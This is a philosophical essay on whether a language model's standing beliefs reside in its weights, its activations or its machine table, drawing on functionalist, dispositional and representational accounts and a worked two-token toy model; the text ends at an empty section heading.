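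Pylyshyn also thinks that saying someone believes something implies that the same person, with exactly the same cognitive capacities, might have believed something incompatible with it, and might still come to do so given the right evidence. Under description A, a model whose weights made it answer "Lyon" would be a different machine with a different architecture, so "Paris" cannot be a belief. Under description B, the same inference code could have run with either set of weights, which satisfies the first half of the condition. But under B the machine cannot revise its weights when evidence arrives, so the context can at most override them for one conversation. A lasting change of belief requires the training rule to be part of the machine, which it is only under description C.

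## Why a belief is not a row of the machine table

Machine-state functionalism identifies mental states with machine table states, and on description A a language model's table states are contexts. So if a model believes that Paris is the capital of France, that belief should be one of these contexts. A standing belief should last while the model does something unrelated, such as translating a recipe. But the model is in the state "The capital of France is", the obvious candidate for this belief, only while its context consists of exactly those words.

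Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States are Not*, argued that the same identification fails for people. They attacked the theory that every creature with a mind has a unique best description as a probabilistic automaton, and that it is in a given psychological state exactly when it is in a given machine table state. The theory requires a best description, not just any description, because one can describe anything as an automaton with a single state that it never leaves.

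Block and Fodor gave six arguments. One concerns how pain feels, and they set it aside because it would threaten every kind of functionalism. The other five are specifically about machine tables.

### Having a state in the table

Beliefs and desires are dispositional, while sensations and thoughts are occurrent. Block and Fodor considered how a defender of the theory might draw this distinction. A creature's occurrent state would be the table state it is in, and its dispositional states would depend on which states its table contains. For example, Harry would believe that plaid ties are hideous because his table includes a certain state, whether or not he is in that state now.

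But a machine could at some time be in any state in its table, so every dispositional state would also be a possible occurrent state. This is true of some dispositions. A person who speaks French is sometimes speaking French, and a greedy person is sometimes being greedy. Block and Fodor pointed out, however, that English has no "is believing that P" to go with "believes that P", and no "is desiring a lollipop" to go with "desires a lollipop". They concluded that many dispositional states are not possible occurrent states, and so cannot be in the table.

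The grammar is weak evidence, because the missing phrases may reflect how English treats verbs for lasting conditions, and many philosophers speak of occurrent beliefs, such as Harry's when his colleague walks in. Block and Fodor saw that a defender could accept an occurrent, perhaps unconscious, state of believing. They replied that nobody yet had independent grounds for accepting one, and that one should resist a model that requires such changes to our concepts. This reply will not persuade someone who already accepts occurrent beliefs.

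The proposal also fails for a language model because a network can have the state without having the belief. A trained model's table contains the context "The capital of France is". The table of a network with random weights contains it too, if the vocabulary and context window are the same, because the states are all the texts that fit in the window. If having that state were enough for the belief, the random network would believe that Paris is the capital of France. The two tables differ only in the probabilities they give for the next token. A defender therefore has to identify states by their probabilities instead of their texts, which leads to another of the arguments.

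### Machines that share one state share them all

Two machine table states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs and the same next states, with the same probabilities. Block and Fodor thought this standard much too fine-grained for psychology. If one person's most probable response to a stubbed toe is "damn" and another's is "darn", they are in different types of pain by this standard.

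The next states must also be the same by this standard. So if two machines share one state, they also share every state that can follow it, every state that can follow those, and so on. If each machine can get from any of its states to any other, the two machines then share all their states. Two such machines that differ in even one state therefore share none.

In the two-token model, changing only the row for 00 replaces all four states. Suppose someone edits that row of the original table, raising the probability of a 1 from 0.50 to 0.60. State 00 is now a different state. State 10 can lead to 00, so it is different too, although its own probabilities are the same as before. States 01 and 11 can both lead to 10, so they also differ from the originals.

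If beliefs were machine table states, two people could share a belief only if they shared every psychological state. Block and Fodor therefore concluded that the standard for sharing a machine table state cannot be the standard for sharing a psychological state, but that some more abstract feature of the table might still pick out psychological states correctly.

### Many beliefs at once

A person's behavior at a given moment may depend on both what they are feeling and what they are thinking. A probabilistic automaton is in only one table state at a time, so it can represent one mental state leading to another but not two acting together. Block and Fodor suggested that a better model would be a set of automata that run in parallel and communicate.

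One can always build a single automaton equivalent to such a set, but the separate states are hard to find in it. Suppose twenty parity detectors run side by side, each tracking a different symbol. Their tables list 40 states in all, while the equivalent single automaton has $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576. No one of these is the state of having received an odd number of "1"s, because that condition holds in half of them.

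Block and Fodor conceded that this argument doesn't refute the theory, since each psychological state could be a table state of one of the parallel automata. But people hold thousands of beliefs at once, so each person would need thousands of automata. There also seems to be no limit to what a person can believe. Someone can believe that 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 2 = 4, 3 + 3 = 6, and so on until memory or lifespan runs out. A machine table is a finite list, so it cannot have a separate state for each of an unlimited number of possible beliefs.

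Block and Fodor presented this as an empirical claim. They could imagine a creature whose way of representing arithmetic allowed only a finite number of arithmetical beliefs, but thought it very unlikely that people are like that. GPT-2 does not seem to be such a creature just because only a finite number of contexts fit in its window. That looks like a limit on memory, which is the sort of limit Block and Fodor wanted to ignore.

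Beliefs also have structure. Believing that P is in some sense part of believing that P and Q, but one entry in a list is not part of another. Block and Fodor compared beliefs with sentences, which speakers build from a fixed vocabulary by applying fixed rules repeatedly. This explains why there is no longest sentence and why different sentences share parts. Block and Fodor thought that a theory of belief would need a similar explanation, and that no list could provide one.

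Block and Fodor concluded that psychological states are more like what they called computational states, which are any states of a machine that one can describe in terms of its inputs, outputs and table states. Kleene's machine for lengthening a row of 1s has only two entries in its table. But "has just turned a row of seven 1s into a row of eight" describes a computational state of that machine, and there is another such state for every other length of row.

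### States with parts

The problems about simultaneous states and structure arise partly because the states of a simple automaton have no parts. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) described automata whose states do have parts. He was responding to Putnam's 1988 argument that every ordinary physical system, even a rock, implements every finite automaton without inputs or outputs, and he wanted a kind of automaton for which nothing like this was true. These automata can also help with Block and Fodor's objections, though Chalmers wasn't replying to them.

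The state of a combinatorial-state automaton is a list of components, each with a finite number of possible values. For each component, a rule determines its next value from the current values of all the components and the inputs. To implement the automaton, a physical system must have a separate region for each component, and the regions must affect one another as the rules require, even for combinations of values that never occur. An ordinary finite automaton can simulate any finite automaton of this kind. Structured states therefore add no computing power, but they constrain the inner workings of an implementing system much more strictly.

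The two-token model becomes a combinatorial-state automaton if its components are the older token $s_1$ and the newer token $s_2$. Chalmers used deterministic rules, but one can easily allow for chance:

$$s_1' = s_2, \qquad s_2' = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{with probability } \sigma(2s_1 - s_2 + b) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In state 10, the machine has a 1 in the older place and a 0 in the newer place at the same time, and both affect what it does next. States 10 and 11 also share a part, the 1 in the older place. This answers the objection about simultaneous states but only partly answers the objection about structure. A state of believing that P and Q could now include the component for believing that P, but the definition doesn't explain how a thinker forms beliefs with new contents out of old parts.

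The parts of a context also don't correspond to standing beliefs. A context can contain the words "Paris is the capital of France" because a user has written "It is false that Paris is the capital of France". And while the model is translating a recipe, its context may have nothing to do with France. Description B fits standing beliefs better because it counts the weights as components of the state. In state 10, the two-token model would have five components, with the values 2, −1, 0, 1 and 0. A standing belief could then be a condition that the first three, the weights, always satisfy, whatever the values of the other two.

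Brown, in *Combinatorial-State Automata and Models of Computation*, objects that these automata don't represent algorithms clearly and can perform any computation in a single step. For example, when GPT-2's window is full, 1,023 of the 1,024 token places take their neighbour's token, and the rule for the last place contains the whole pass through the network without showing its steps. Showing how the network arrives at its answer would require adding components for the activations. Miłkowski (2011) objects that specifying every computation in this way makes Chalmers's account too narrow to explain what behavioural scientists want to explain. Both criticisms are about combinatorial-state automata as a general account of computation, but the reply to Block and Fodor needs only the weaker claim that a machine's states can have parts.

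### A property of the whole table

Block and Fodor mentioned another way to save a link between beliefs and machine tables, which is to treat a belief as an abstract property of the whole table. In their deliberately far-fetched example, a creature has a certain belief about the sun's distance exactly when the opening columns of its table contain only odd integers. A machine has such a property whatever state it is in.

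A less arbitrary example is that the two-token model makes a 1 more likely than not whenever the older token is a 1. For this to be true, the rows for 10 and 11 must both give a 1 a probability above 0.5, since each row covers only one value of the newer token. The model still has this property in state 00, where the property doesn't affect the next token.

Changing $b$ changes every row, but it doesn't always remove the property.

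| State | Probability of 1 at $b = 0$ | At $b = 0.1$ | At $b = -1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| 01 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| 11 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

The models at $b = 0$ and $b = 0.1$ have no state in common by the standard for machine table states, but they share the property of making a 1 more likely than a 0 whenever the older token is a 1. The model at $b = -1.2$ lacks this property because it makes a 0 more likely after 11. With the other two weights fixed, the property holds for every $b$ above −1. Changing the temperature doesn't remove it, because that never moves a probability across 0.5.

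If beliefs are properties of this kind, two thinkers with different machine tables can share a belief, and one thinker can hold many beliefs at once, including inactive ones. The weights would then determine the machine's rule, and the beliefs would be features of that rule, so we would not have to choose between treating the weights as a rule and treating them as a set of beliefs.

Block and Fodor regarded this as giving up the theory, because it no longer matches each psychological state with a machine table state. But Putnam had already proposed something similar when he tied the capacity for pain to the kind of machine table a creature has. *Functionalism, computationalism, and mental states* (Piccinini, 2004) quotes an earlier Putnam paper, first delivered in 1962, that applied the idea to belief. Putnam wrote that knowing for certain that someone has a particular belief involves knowing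 something about that person's functional organisation, which for a Turing machine is given by its machine table.

### Which properties count

Block and Fodor also complained that the new claim is much weaker than the old one. Any two different tables differ in some property. So the claim that each belief corresponds to some property of the table amounts to little more than the claim that two thinkers with the same table have the same beliefs. Even a dualist could agree, because, as Putnam remarked, a body and a soul together could be a probabilistic automaton.

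Naming a particular property makes the claim stronger, because a machine can then lack it, as the two-token model does at $b = -1.2$. But a named property is not automatically a belief, since nobody would say the two-token model has beliefs about 1s.

It is also hard to name the right property for a real belief. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France won't always make "Paris" probable when the text asks for France's capital, because the user may have asked for a wrong answer, and such a request surely doesn't remove the belief. We could define the belief by that tendency and add an exception for cases in which the model is trying to give a wrong answer, but the definition would then mention another mental state. Block describes the same difficulty for behaviourists, who tried to define mental states by stimuli and responses.

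Block explains how functionalists can define all these states together, using a method named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. His example is a deliberately silly theory of pain. Pin pricks cause pain, pain causes worry and loud noises, and worry causes a wrinkled brow. Replacing "pain" with $x_1$ and "worry" with $x_2$ turns the theory into a pattern $T(x_1, x_2)$ that mentions only pin pricks, noises and brows. Then

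$$y \text{ has pain} \iff \exists x_1 \exists x_2\,[\,T(x_1, x_2) \text{ and } y \text{ has } x_1\,].$$

In words, someone is in pain if they are in a state that is related in these ways to another state, to pin pricks and to behaviour.

A theory of the Paris belief could work similarly. The belief would lead a model to write "Paris" if the model aimed to answer correctly, and to name some other city if it aimed to mislead. The belief and the aims would be whatever properties play these roles. This is a much stronger claim than that beliefs depend on the table, because a model might have nothing that plays the belief's role separately from the aim's. But the definition can be only as good as the theory it starts from, and nobody has a complete theory of this kind even for people.

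Block and Fodor preferred to let psychological laws determine which states are of the same type. Physicists likewise classify particles by charge and not by distance from the North Pole, because there are fundamental laws about charge and none about that distance. Piccinini points out that Block and Fodor still restricted psychological states to computational ones and gave no reason for doing so. If psychologists are to decide, they might find that the right types are not computational.

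If a language model's states are contexts, its machine table also lacks the internal states that functionalists hoped would improve on behaviourism. The table lists only how likely each token is after each text. Every property of the table is therefore a tendency to produce some texts in response to others, and what happens inside the network matters only through its effect on the output.

Chalmers gives an example of what such a description can miss. One machine outputs 0 for every number it receives. Another tests whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way, so the two behave identically. Similarly, two networks could have the same table of contexts while working quite differently inside. This may not matter to someone who thinks that believing is just being disposed to respond in fitting ways, but someone who thinks that beliefs are stored representations will need to look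 at the weights and activations themselves.

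## The weights as the seat of standing beliefs

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) is about explaining AI systems through their propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be so. Chalmers says in passing that a neural network would encode occurrent attitudes in its activations and dispositional ones in its weights. His example of a dispositional attitude is his belief that Paris is the capital of France, which he has even while he is asleep.

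Chalmers gives no argument for this assignment, but it is appealing because the weights stay the same while activations change with every input, just as a person's opinions persist during sleep. To avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds, he allows for generalized attitudes that even a thermostat can have when it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70.

However, a running model's context and cache can also store a fact for later use. If a user mentions in her first message that her train leaves at six, the model may use this forty messages later, even if nothing in between concerned trains. So either the context can also be the seat of standing beliefs, though short-lived ones, or a standing belief is more than information stored until it is needed. The word "encode" also leaves open whether the weights are the model's beliefs or only the reason it has them.

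### A belief and its basis

Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, describes dispositions with statements of the form "if condition C holds, object O will (or is likely to) enter state S." The trigger is C coming to hold, and the manifestation is O entering S. Salt is soluble because it tends to dissolve (the manifestation) when someone puts it in water (the trigger). Philosophers often add the basis of the disposition, the underlying property that makes the thing respond as it does. For salt, this is the way charged atoms hold together in a crystal.

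| | Salt | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition | To dissolve in water | To answer, infer and act as if Paris is the capital of France |
| Trigger | Contact with water | A context in which France's capital matters |
| Manifestation | Dissolving | The resulting activations and text |
| Basis | Crystal structure | Trained weights |

On this analysis the weights are the basis of the belief and not the belief itself. Different bases can support the same disposition, as the two-token model shows. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be its weights on the older and the newer token. The model makes a 1 more likely than a 0 whenever the older token is a 1 if and only if

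$$w_1 + b > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad w_1 + w_2 + b > 0.$$

The original weights (2, −1, 0) satisfy both conditions, and so do (3, −2, 0) and (1, 1, 1). A model with any of these settings has the disposition, so the disposition cannot be identical to any one setting.

Some philosophers identify a disposition with its basis. On their view, the solubility of salt is its crystal structure. But this doesn't make the whole set of weights a belief. If the belief that Paris is the capital of France and the belief that Berlin is the capital of Germany were each identical with all the weights, the two would be the same belief. These philosophers would therefore have to identify each belief with a different part or property of the weights.

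The weights are only part of the basis for any standing beliefs the model has, because they affect what the model does only in combination with the architecture and the software that runs it. A file of weights on a disk is therefore a poor match for a sleeping person, who only has to wake up. A model that is loaded and waiting for a request is a closer match.

The weights also help determine the machine table, so they can be the basis of both a rule and a belief. It is an open question whether the model's dispositions amount to a belief, and whether that depends on how the weights produce them.

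### If only the dispositions matter

Schwitzgebel holds that believing something is just matching a dispositional stereotype, the cluster of dispositions that people are apt to associate with that belief. How those dispositions are produced doesn't matter. Someone who believes that there is beer in her fridge will typically say so if the subject comes up, go to the fridge when she wants a beer, infer that there is something in the fridge, and be surprised if she opens it and finds no beer. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. The more of them she has, and the more central they are to the stereotype, the more appropriate it is to say that she has the belief.

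He compares beliefs with traits such as being hot-tempered. A hot-tempered person gets angry at minor provocations and is slow to cool off after a fight. Being hot-tempered is just having dispositions like these, whether they come from hormones or upbringing. If beliefs are similar, a model's weights matter only because they make the right conditionals true. A giant table with the same probabilities would give a model the same dispositions to produce text.

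Schwitzgebel also answers the problem of exceptions, which makes it hard to define a belief by a list of behaviours. Joe may believe that there is beer in his fridge but be so stingy that he tells a thirsty guest there is none. His denial doesn't count against his having the belief, because the stereotype describes what people do when all else is equal. Schwitzgebel leaves the decision about which deviations are excusable to practised judgment. He thinks that a general rule, such as excusing deviations within a narrow range of circumstances, would only spell out what "all else being equal" already meant. On this view, a model that answers "Lyon" because a user has asked for a wrong answer may still believe that the capital of France is Paris. But if it answers "Lyon" to a plain question, and no misunderstanding or instruction explains it, the answer counts against the belief.

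Conscious experience poses a more serious difficulty for crediting a model with beliefs. Schwitzgebel counts dispositions to feel surprise or to say things silently to oneself as much as dispositions to behave. A model without conscious experience would have none of these. It could still have beliefs, since no single disposition is necessary, but lacking the whole category would probably make it one of his in-between cases, in which it is not quite right either to say that someone has a belief or to deny it. How closely a believer's dispositions must match those typical of a belief depends on the describer's purposes. An engineer who wants to predict a model's answers could therefore reasonably credit it with beliefs, while someone interested in its experiences might not.

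### If a belief must be stored

Schwitzgebel argued against what he took to be the majority view, that believing something requires having a mental representation of it. On that view, a model believes that Paris is the capital of France only if something in it has that content. Chalmers groups many theories of content around two ideas, information and use. On the information view, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions. For example, a neuron that fires when edges are in view represents edges. On the use view, a state represents X if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at X.

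The neuron can correlate with edges because it fires at some times and not at others. Frozen weights have the same values whatever is happening, so if they carry information in this sense, the correlation has to come from their history. If the training text had consistently named Lyon as the capital, the weights would have come out differently. Chalmers mentions theories that look for the correlation in the environment where a system evolved or learned, and such a theory could apply to weights. The idea of use is easier to apply, because researchers can change some of the weights and see how the model's answers change.

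But most of the methods that Chalmers reviews examine activations. One is to use a probe, a classifier trained to detect a fact from a network's activations. He describes a 2023 experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues used probes on a network that played the board game Othello. The probes could detect whether there was a black tile on the square e4. When the researchers changed the activations to ones that the probe classified as a white tile, the network made moves better suited to a white tile.

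This is fairly good evidence that the activations represented the board. The weights cannot have held the fact that e4 was black, because that was true at some moments and false at others while the weights stayed the same. They held whatever the network needed to work out the position from the moves. So on Chalmers's assignment, probes detect something like occurrent judgments, and they can reveal a standing belief only indirectly, when an input makes the network use it.

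### One cause behind many answers

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) adapts the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge, which requires more than the right behaviour but less than an explicit stored statement. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it looks the rule up, as a program with a database of facts does. It merely conforms to the rule if its outputs happen to match it. It has tacit knowledge of the rule if it doesn't look the rule up but one internal structure causes all the responses that the rule describes.

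Budding illustrates this with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". One version has memorised the answer to each prompt separately. Another handles all the prompts about the Eiffel Tower with a single mechanism, a causal common factor. Both answer the same prompts correctly, but an experimenter can tell them apart by changing their internal workings. Changing the common factor to produce "Berlin" changes the answer to every prompt about the Eiffel Tower, while a similar change in the memorising version affects one prompt but not its paraphrases. Only the version with the common factor has tacit knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

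Schwitzgebel could accept that the two versions differ in what they believe, but for another reason. A network that memorised its prompts would probably fail on new ones, so it would lack many of the dispositions in the stereotype. If it had somehow memorised every possible prompt, then of the two accounts, only Davies's would still give a reason to treat the versions differently.

Davies himself doubted that neural networks could have tacit knowledge. He also required inputs with a common meaning to share some property, so that the network can send them all through the same mechanism. In many networks the activation pattern for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so he thought the shared property was missing. Budding relaxes this requirement for language models, and thinks it is enough that they give similar inputs nearby vectors.

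The relaxation may be unnecessary for repeated words, because GPT-2 starts from the same token vector at every occurrence of "coffee" and brings in the surrounding words only later. It is needed for paraphrases that use different words, but nearness is weak evidence there. The vectors for "Paris" and "Berlin" are probably close together too, and a network that sent both through the same mechanism would confuse the two cities.

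The case for tacit knowledge therefore depends mostly on experiments that alter real networks. Budding relies on a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited weights in a middle layer of GPT-J, an early language model, to change its answer to a question about a single fact. Its answers to paraphrases of the question largely changed too. Budding calls this evidence compelling but preliminary, and accepts that a common factor behind the answers might extend over several layers.

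Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge is a kind of belief. Philosophers have doubted it because people are often unaware of what they tacitly know, may lack the concepts to state it, and use it only for particular tasks. For example, a speaker can follow a rule of grammar without being able to state it, and uses it only for handling sentences. These doubts apply less to the fact that Paris is the capital of France, which a model can state and use in many tasks. But a representationalist would still require more than Davies does, because a causal common factor need not have any content.

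### Knowledge in the connections

Researchers were already describing weights as knowledge in the 1980s, when "connectionism" was the usual name for modelling the mind with neural networks. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, explains that one unit of a network influences another by its activation multiplied by the weight between them. He says the weights are "usually regarded as encoding the system's knowledge" and in this sense "play the role of the program in a conventional computer". He accepts both descriptions, and adds that many such networks program themselves, because their learning procedures tune the weights.

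Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, thought that some connectionist models seriously conflicted with the ordinary idea of belief. They argued that beliefs, as ordinarily understood, are separate states with contents, and that each can cause behaviour and other beliefs by itself. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

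In another of their examples, Inspector Clouseau believes that the butler claims to have spent the evening at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. He also believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either his belief about the hotel or his belief about the train could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying. Ordinary psychology assumes that there is usually a fact about which one did.

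Many older models of memory allow for such facts. In a semantic network, each proposition has its own node, linked to the concepts it involves. A modeller can delete one node without affecting the rest, and can check which nodes were active during an inference. Ramsey and colleagues contrast these models with networks in which the same weights hold all the propositions at once. They argue that if networks of that kind are the right account of human memory, then beliefs as we ordinarily understand them don't exist. They don't claim that the networks are right, and they accept that someone who finds the conclusion absurd could use the argument against connectionism.

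The two-token model shows on a small scale how weights can hold several things at once. The sum for context 11 always equals the sum for 01 plus the sum for 10, minus the sum for 00. With the original weights, this is −1 + 2 − 0, or 1. No change to the weights can therefore alter only the row for 11. Larger networks have far more freedom, but a single weight can still contribute to many answers.

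This is a problem for anyone who thinks each belief is a separate part of the weights, but less of a problem if the same weights are the basis of many beliefs. The crystal structure of salt makes it both soluble and brittle, and these are separate dispositions although no part of the crystal belongs to only one of them. Similarly, a model could have separate beliefs about Paris and Berlin without having separate weights for them. We would need experiments to find out whether it could lose one belief and keep the other, as Henry did.

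Clouseau's inference is harder to account for. Suppose a language model drew the same conclusion about the butler. If the same weights were the basis of both its beliefs, we could not tell from the weights which belief it used. We might be able to tell from the activations, because the two beliefs have different manifestations. If the activations leading to the conclusion represented the closed hotel and not the cancelled train, the model probably used its belief about the hotel.

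### Unlimited beliefs from a finite file

If a standing belief is just a disposition, a model seems to have far too many of them. Chalmers raises this problem for thought logging, his proposed tool for listing an AI system's attitudes over time. A system that believes $p$ arguably also has the dispositional belief that $p$ or $q$, for every proposition $q$. A model that believes that Paris is the capital of France would then also believe that either Paris is the capital of France or the moon is made of cheese. Chalmers suggests that the log could leave out dispositional attitudes or list only the most significant ones. This would keep the log manageable but leave open how many beliefs the weights support.

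The difficulty is that the word "belief" would cover almost anything a model could be brought to agree with. Storage space isn't a problem, because a finite mechanism can have an unlimited number of dispositions, as Kleene's machine does for rows of 1s.

The philosopher Robert Audi distinguishes dispositional beliefs, which a person already holds, from dispositions to believe, which are a readiness to form a belief when the question arises. Most people would agree at once that Paris has more inhabitants than a football team has players, but hardly anybody believes this before someone asks. The sentence about the moon and the cheese looks similar, in that the model is disposed to accept it but need not have believed it all along.

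It is harder to say where the line between a standing belief and a disposition to believe falls in a network, because even the answer "Paris" is calculated. One proposal is to count how much computation it takes to make a standing attitude occurrent. The small GPT-2 needs roughly 250 million multiplications and additions for each token, whether the question is easy or hard, so one could count tokens instead. A model can give the capital of France in its next token, but it may have to write out many intermediate steps to multiply two six-digit numbers, which suggests that it had only a disposition to believe the result.

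Counting tokens doesn't settle every case. If a user asks whether the sentence about the moon and the cheese is true, a good model can probably answer "True" in its next token, just as it can answer "Paris". Telling the two cases apart would require looking within a single step, perhaps at how many layers each answer needs. A larger model can also do in one step what a smaller one has to write out. The count is therefore a better measure of how readily available a belief is than of whether the model has it.

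On Schwitzgebel's account, we need not count most of the extra beliefs separately. He includes a readiness to draw conclusions in the stereotype for a belief, as when someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge infers that there is beer in the house. A readiness to accept endless trivial consequences of $p$ can therefore be part of believing $p$.

### Weights that are never idle

Chalmers describes dispositional attitudes as typically inactive. But a dense model puts every token through all its layers' weights, so nothing in it seems inactive. It translates a recipe with the same weight matrices it would use to name the capital of France, whereas a semantic network would leave most of its nodes dormant during any one task. So it may seem wrong to say that the weights hold inactive beliefs.

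The objection rests on confusing the activity of the weights with the activity of the belief. The philosopher Gary Bartlett understands occurrent states as active states. On his account, whether a model's belief is occurrent depends on whether the state of believing is active, and that state can be inactive while its basis is active. Similarly, the bonds in a dry grain of salt hold it together all the time, even though the grain isn't dissolving.

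In state 00 of the two-token model, the network multiplies $w_1$ and $w_2$ by 0, so neither weight has any effect. Changing $w_1$ from 2 to −2 would remove the model's disposition to favour a 1 after an older 1. This change would leave the probability of a 1 at 0.50 in state 00 but lower it from 0.88 to 0.12 in state 10. The disposition is therefore inactive in state 00 and active in state 10, even though the network performs the same operations with the same weights in both.

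One could test a large model in the same way, by changing its weights so that it no longer responds as if Paris is the capital of France. If it still translated the recipe exactly as before, that would be good evidence that the belief had been inactive during the translation. In practice the edit would probably change many probabilities slightly, because the weights contribute to so much else. Some of those changes might be side effects unrelated to the belief. Inactivity in a large model may therefore be a matter of degree, and the test can only be as precise as the edit.

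When a question about France arrives, the weights are no more active than before, but the activations and the answer now depend on the disposition. On this analysis, the resulting judgment manifests the belief and is not the belief itself in a different condition. Chalmers similarly suggests calling an active state a judgment and keeping "belief" for the dispositional one. This distinction would also explain why English has no "is believing that P", as Block and Fodor observed.

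## Whether a model's answers are steady enough for standing belief

A standing belief should show up in response to many different triggers. Harry, who dislikes plaid ties, frowns at them in shops, refuses one as a present and thinks less of a colleague who wears one. But a language model's answers can change a great deal with the prompt. With the same weights, a model may name Paris as the capital of France in one conversation and New York in another, because the second user claimed that the BBC had reported it. A model that normally says the Earth goes round the Sun may deny it when a user asks it to play a medieval astronomer.

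In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider the instability of models' answers potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. A model whose answers are unstable may lack the dispositions that make up a belief, and a stored representation that guides behaviour under some prompts but not others may not function as a belief.

### No belief, a masked belief or many believers

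One response is that a model whose answers are unsteady has no belief on the subject. This is plausible when irrelevant details change the answer. Suppose a model answers "yes" both when asked whether a drug is safe and when asked whether it is dangerous. The model is consistent only in its tendency to agree. The response is less plausible for the capital of France, which a good model gets right unless the prompt pushes it towards another answer.

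Perhaps the model keeps its belief and the prompt masks it. Salt coated in wax doesn't dissolve in water, but it is still soluble. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, requires a believer's dispositions to be robust across a wide variety of situations, but allows exceptions for masking and unusual circumstances. His example is someone preparing to play a character who likes plaid dungarees. A model playing an astronomer seems similar.

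Without some limit, masking could protect any attribution of belief. One could say that the model believes Lyon is the capital of France and that ordinary questions mask this belief. But the model answers "Paris" when the prompt mentions neither city, while a prompt normally has to supply "Lyon" to get that answer. The astronomer is a harder case, because the user need not mention the Sun. Still, the weights could carry both the fact that the Earth orbits the Sun and the fact that medieval astronomers thought otherwise, and the prompt would determine which one the model uses.

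We could also check whether an actor's old opinion comes back after the performance. The same check is of little use with a frozen model, because a new conversation starts with the same weights and without the earlier text. The model's old tendencies will therefore return, whatever it believed during the earlier conversation.

A belief could also belong to the weights and the context together. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session with a model might produce a separate agent. One day's agent wants to win at chess and has no interest in poetry, and the next day's agent writes poems. If the agents in two conversations disagreed about France, that would be no more puzzling than two people disagreeing. The drawback is that beliefs would last only as long as a conversation, and a model that was loaded and waiting for a request would have none. A defender could reply that nearly every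 agent these weights produce will believe that Paris is the capital of France, and that we can attribute such widely shared beliefs to the weights.

An argument by the philosopher Grace Helton also favours separate agents. Like Pylyshyn, she holds that a believer must be able to change its mind given strong enough evidence, and frozen weights never respond to evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein think that, on Helton's premises, a model could have occurrent beliefs in its activations without any dispositional ones. Its weights would hold only "unchanging dispositional representations", which guide its answers but are not beliefs.

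### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel doubts that a system without conscious experience can have beliefs, but people will still want a convenient way to talk about how AI systems are likely to respond. So in 2023 he proposed a thinner notion, belief*, which leaves experience out. A model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, and frequently says things that fit with it when it matters to another topic. The model must also rarely deny it or claim not to know it, and commonly draw the obvious conclusions from it. At the time, he thought GPT-4 might meet these conditions for Paris, since it stuck to its answer when he suggested Nice, but he didn't think it believed* that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table.

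The conditions for belief* don't cover what happens inside the model, so whether a model has a belief* depends almost entirely on how steady its answers are. But words such as "consistently" and "rarely" are inexact, and the conditions don't specify which prompts count. Someone who includes requests to play a character will find fewer beliefs* than someone who leaves them out.

Schwitzgebel expects that people will often forget the asterisk. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, thinks such loose talk is risky. As models get better at imitating human language, people increasingly tend to see them as more human-like than they are, and words such as "knows" and "believes" make this worse. A bare language model only predicts how a piece of text is likely to continue, whereas we ordinarily attribute beliefs to agents that interact with the world and can find out that they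 were wrong. Shanahan accepts that talk of belief becomes more appropriate when a model is part of a larger system with tools, images or a robot body.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that the point about prediction confuses a system's goal with its way of achieving it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people still track the truth in many areas. A model might likewise track the truth because this helps it predict text. The reply shows that training on prediction doesn't rule out beliefs. It doesn't answer the point about interacting with the world, but many models now use web browsers and code editors, and so meet Shanahan's condition better than bare models do.

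### Four standards for a representation of truth

Herrmann and Levinstein look for a model's beliefs in an internal feature that distinguishes sentences the model treats as true from those it treats as false. They propose four standards for such a feature, which it can meet to varying degrees.

| Standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The mark is mostly right on subjects the model should know about |
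| Coherence | The marks are roughly consistent with each other, and rewording a sentence doesn't change its mark |
| Uniformity | Researchers can read the mark in the same way for cities, numbers and other subjects |
| Use | The model relies on the mark to work out what to write |

No single standard, such as accuracy or coherence, is enough. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined probes that other researchers had trained to separate true sentences from false ones. The probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time on one set of common facts, but this fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had apparently found something that merely correlated with truth in the original sentences. Coherence alone is also too weak, because a marker for "most Westerners believe this" could be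 fairly consistent too.

Probes read activations, so all four standards apply to activations first. But accuracy, coherence and uniformity also apply to the weights, because testing them means comparing many runs. If the same pattern of activations marks true sentences about cities in one run and about numbers in another, the explanation must be in the trained weights that both runs share. The fourth standard, use, concerns activations more directly. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella for a rainy day. A researcher then alters its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" counts as false, and the model recommends a newspaper instead. This would show that the activations guided the advice on that occasion.

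None of Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria requires a belief to persist from one prompt to another. A model could meet them all when it answers plain questions and still deny those answers when it plays a character. Herrmann and Levinstein leave stability over time for later work, partly because researchers had no good way to measure it. They suggest only that some beliefs should perhaps persist as a model takes in new information within a conversation.

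### Predicting decisions from a stated belief

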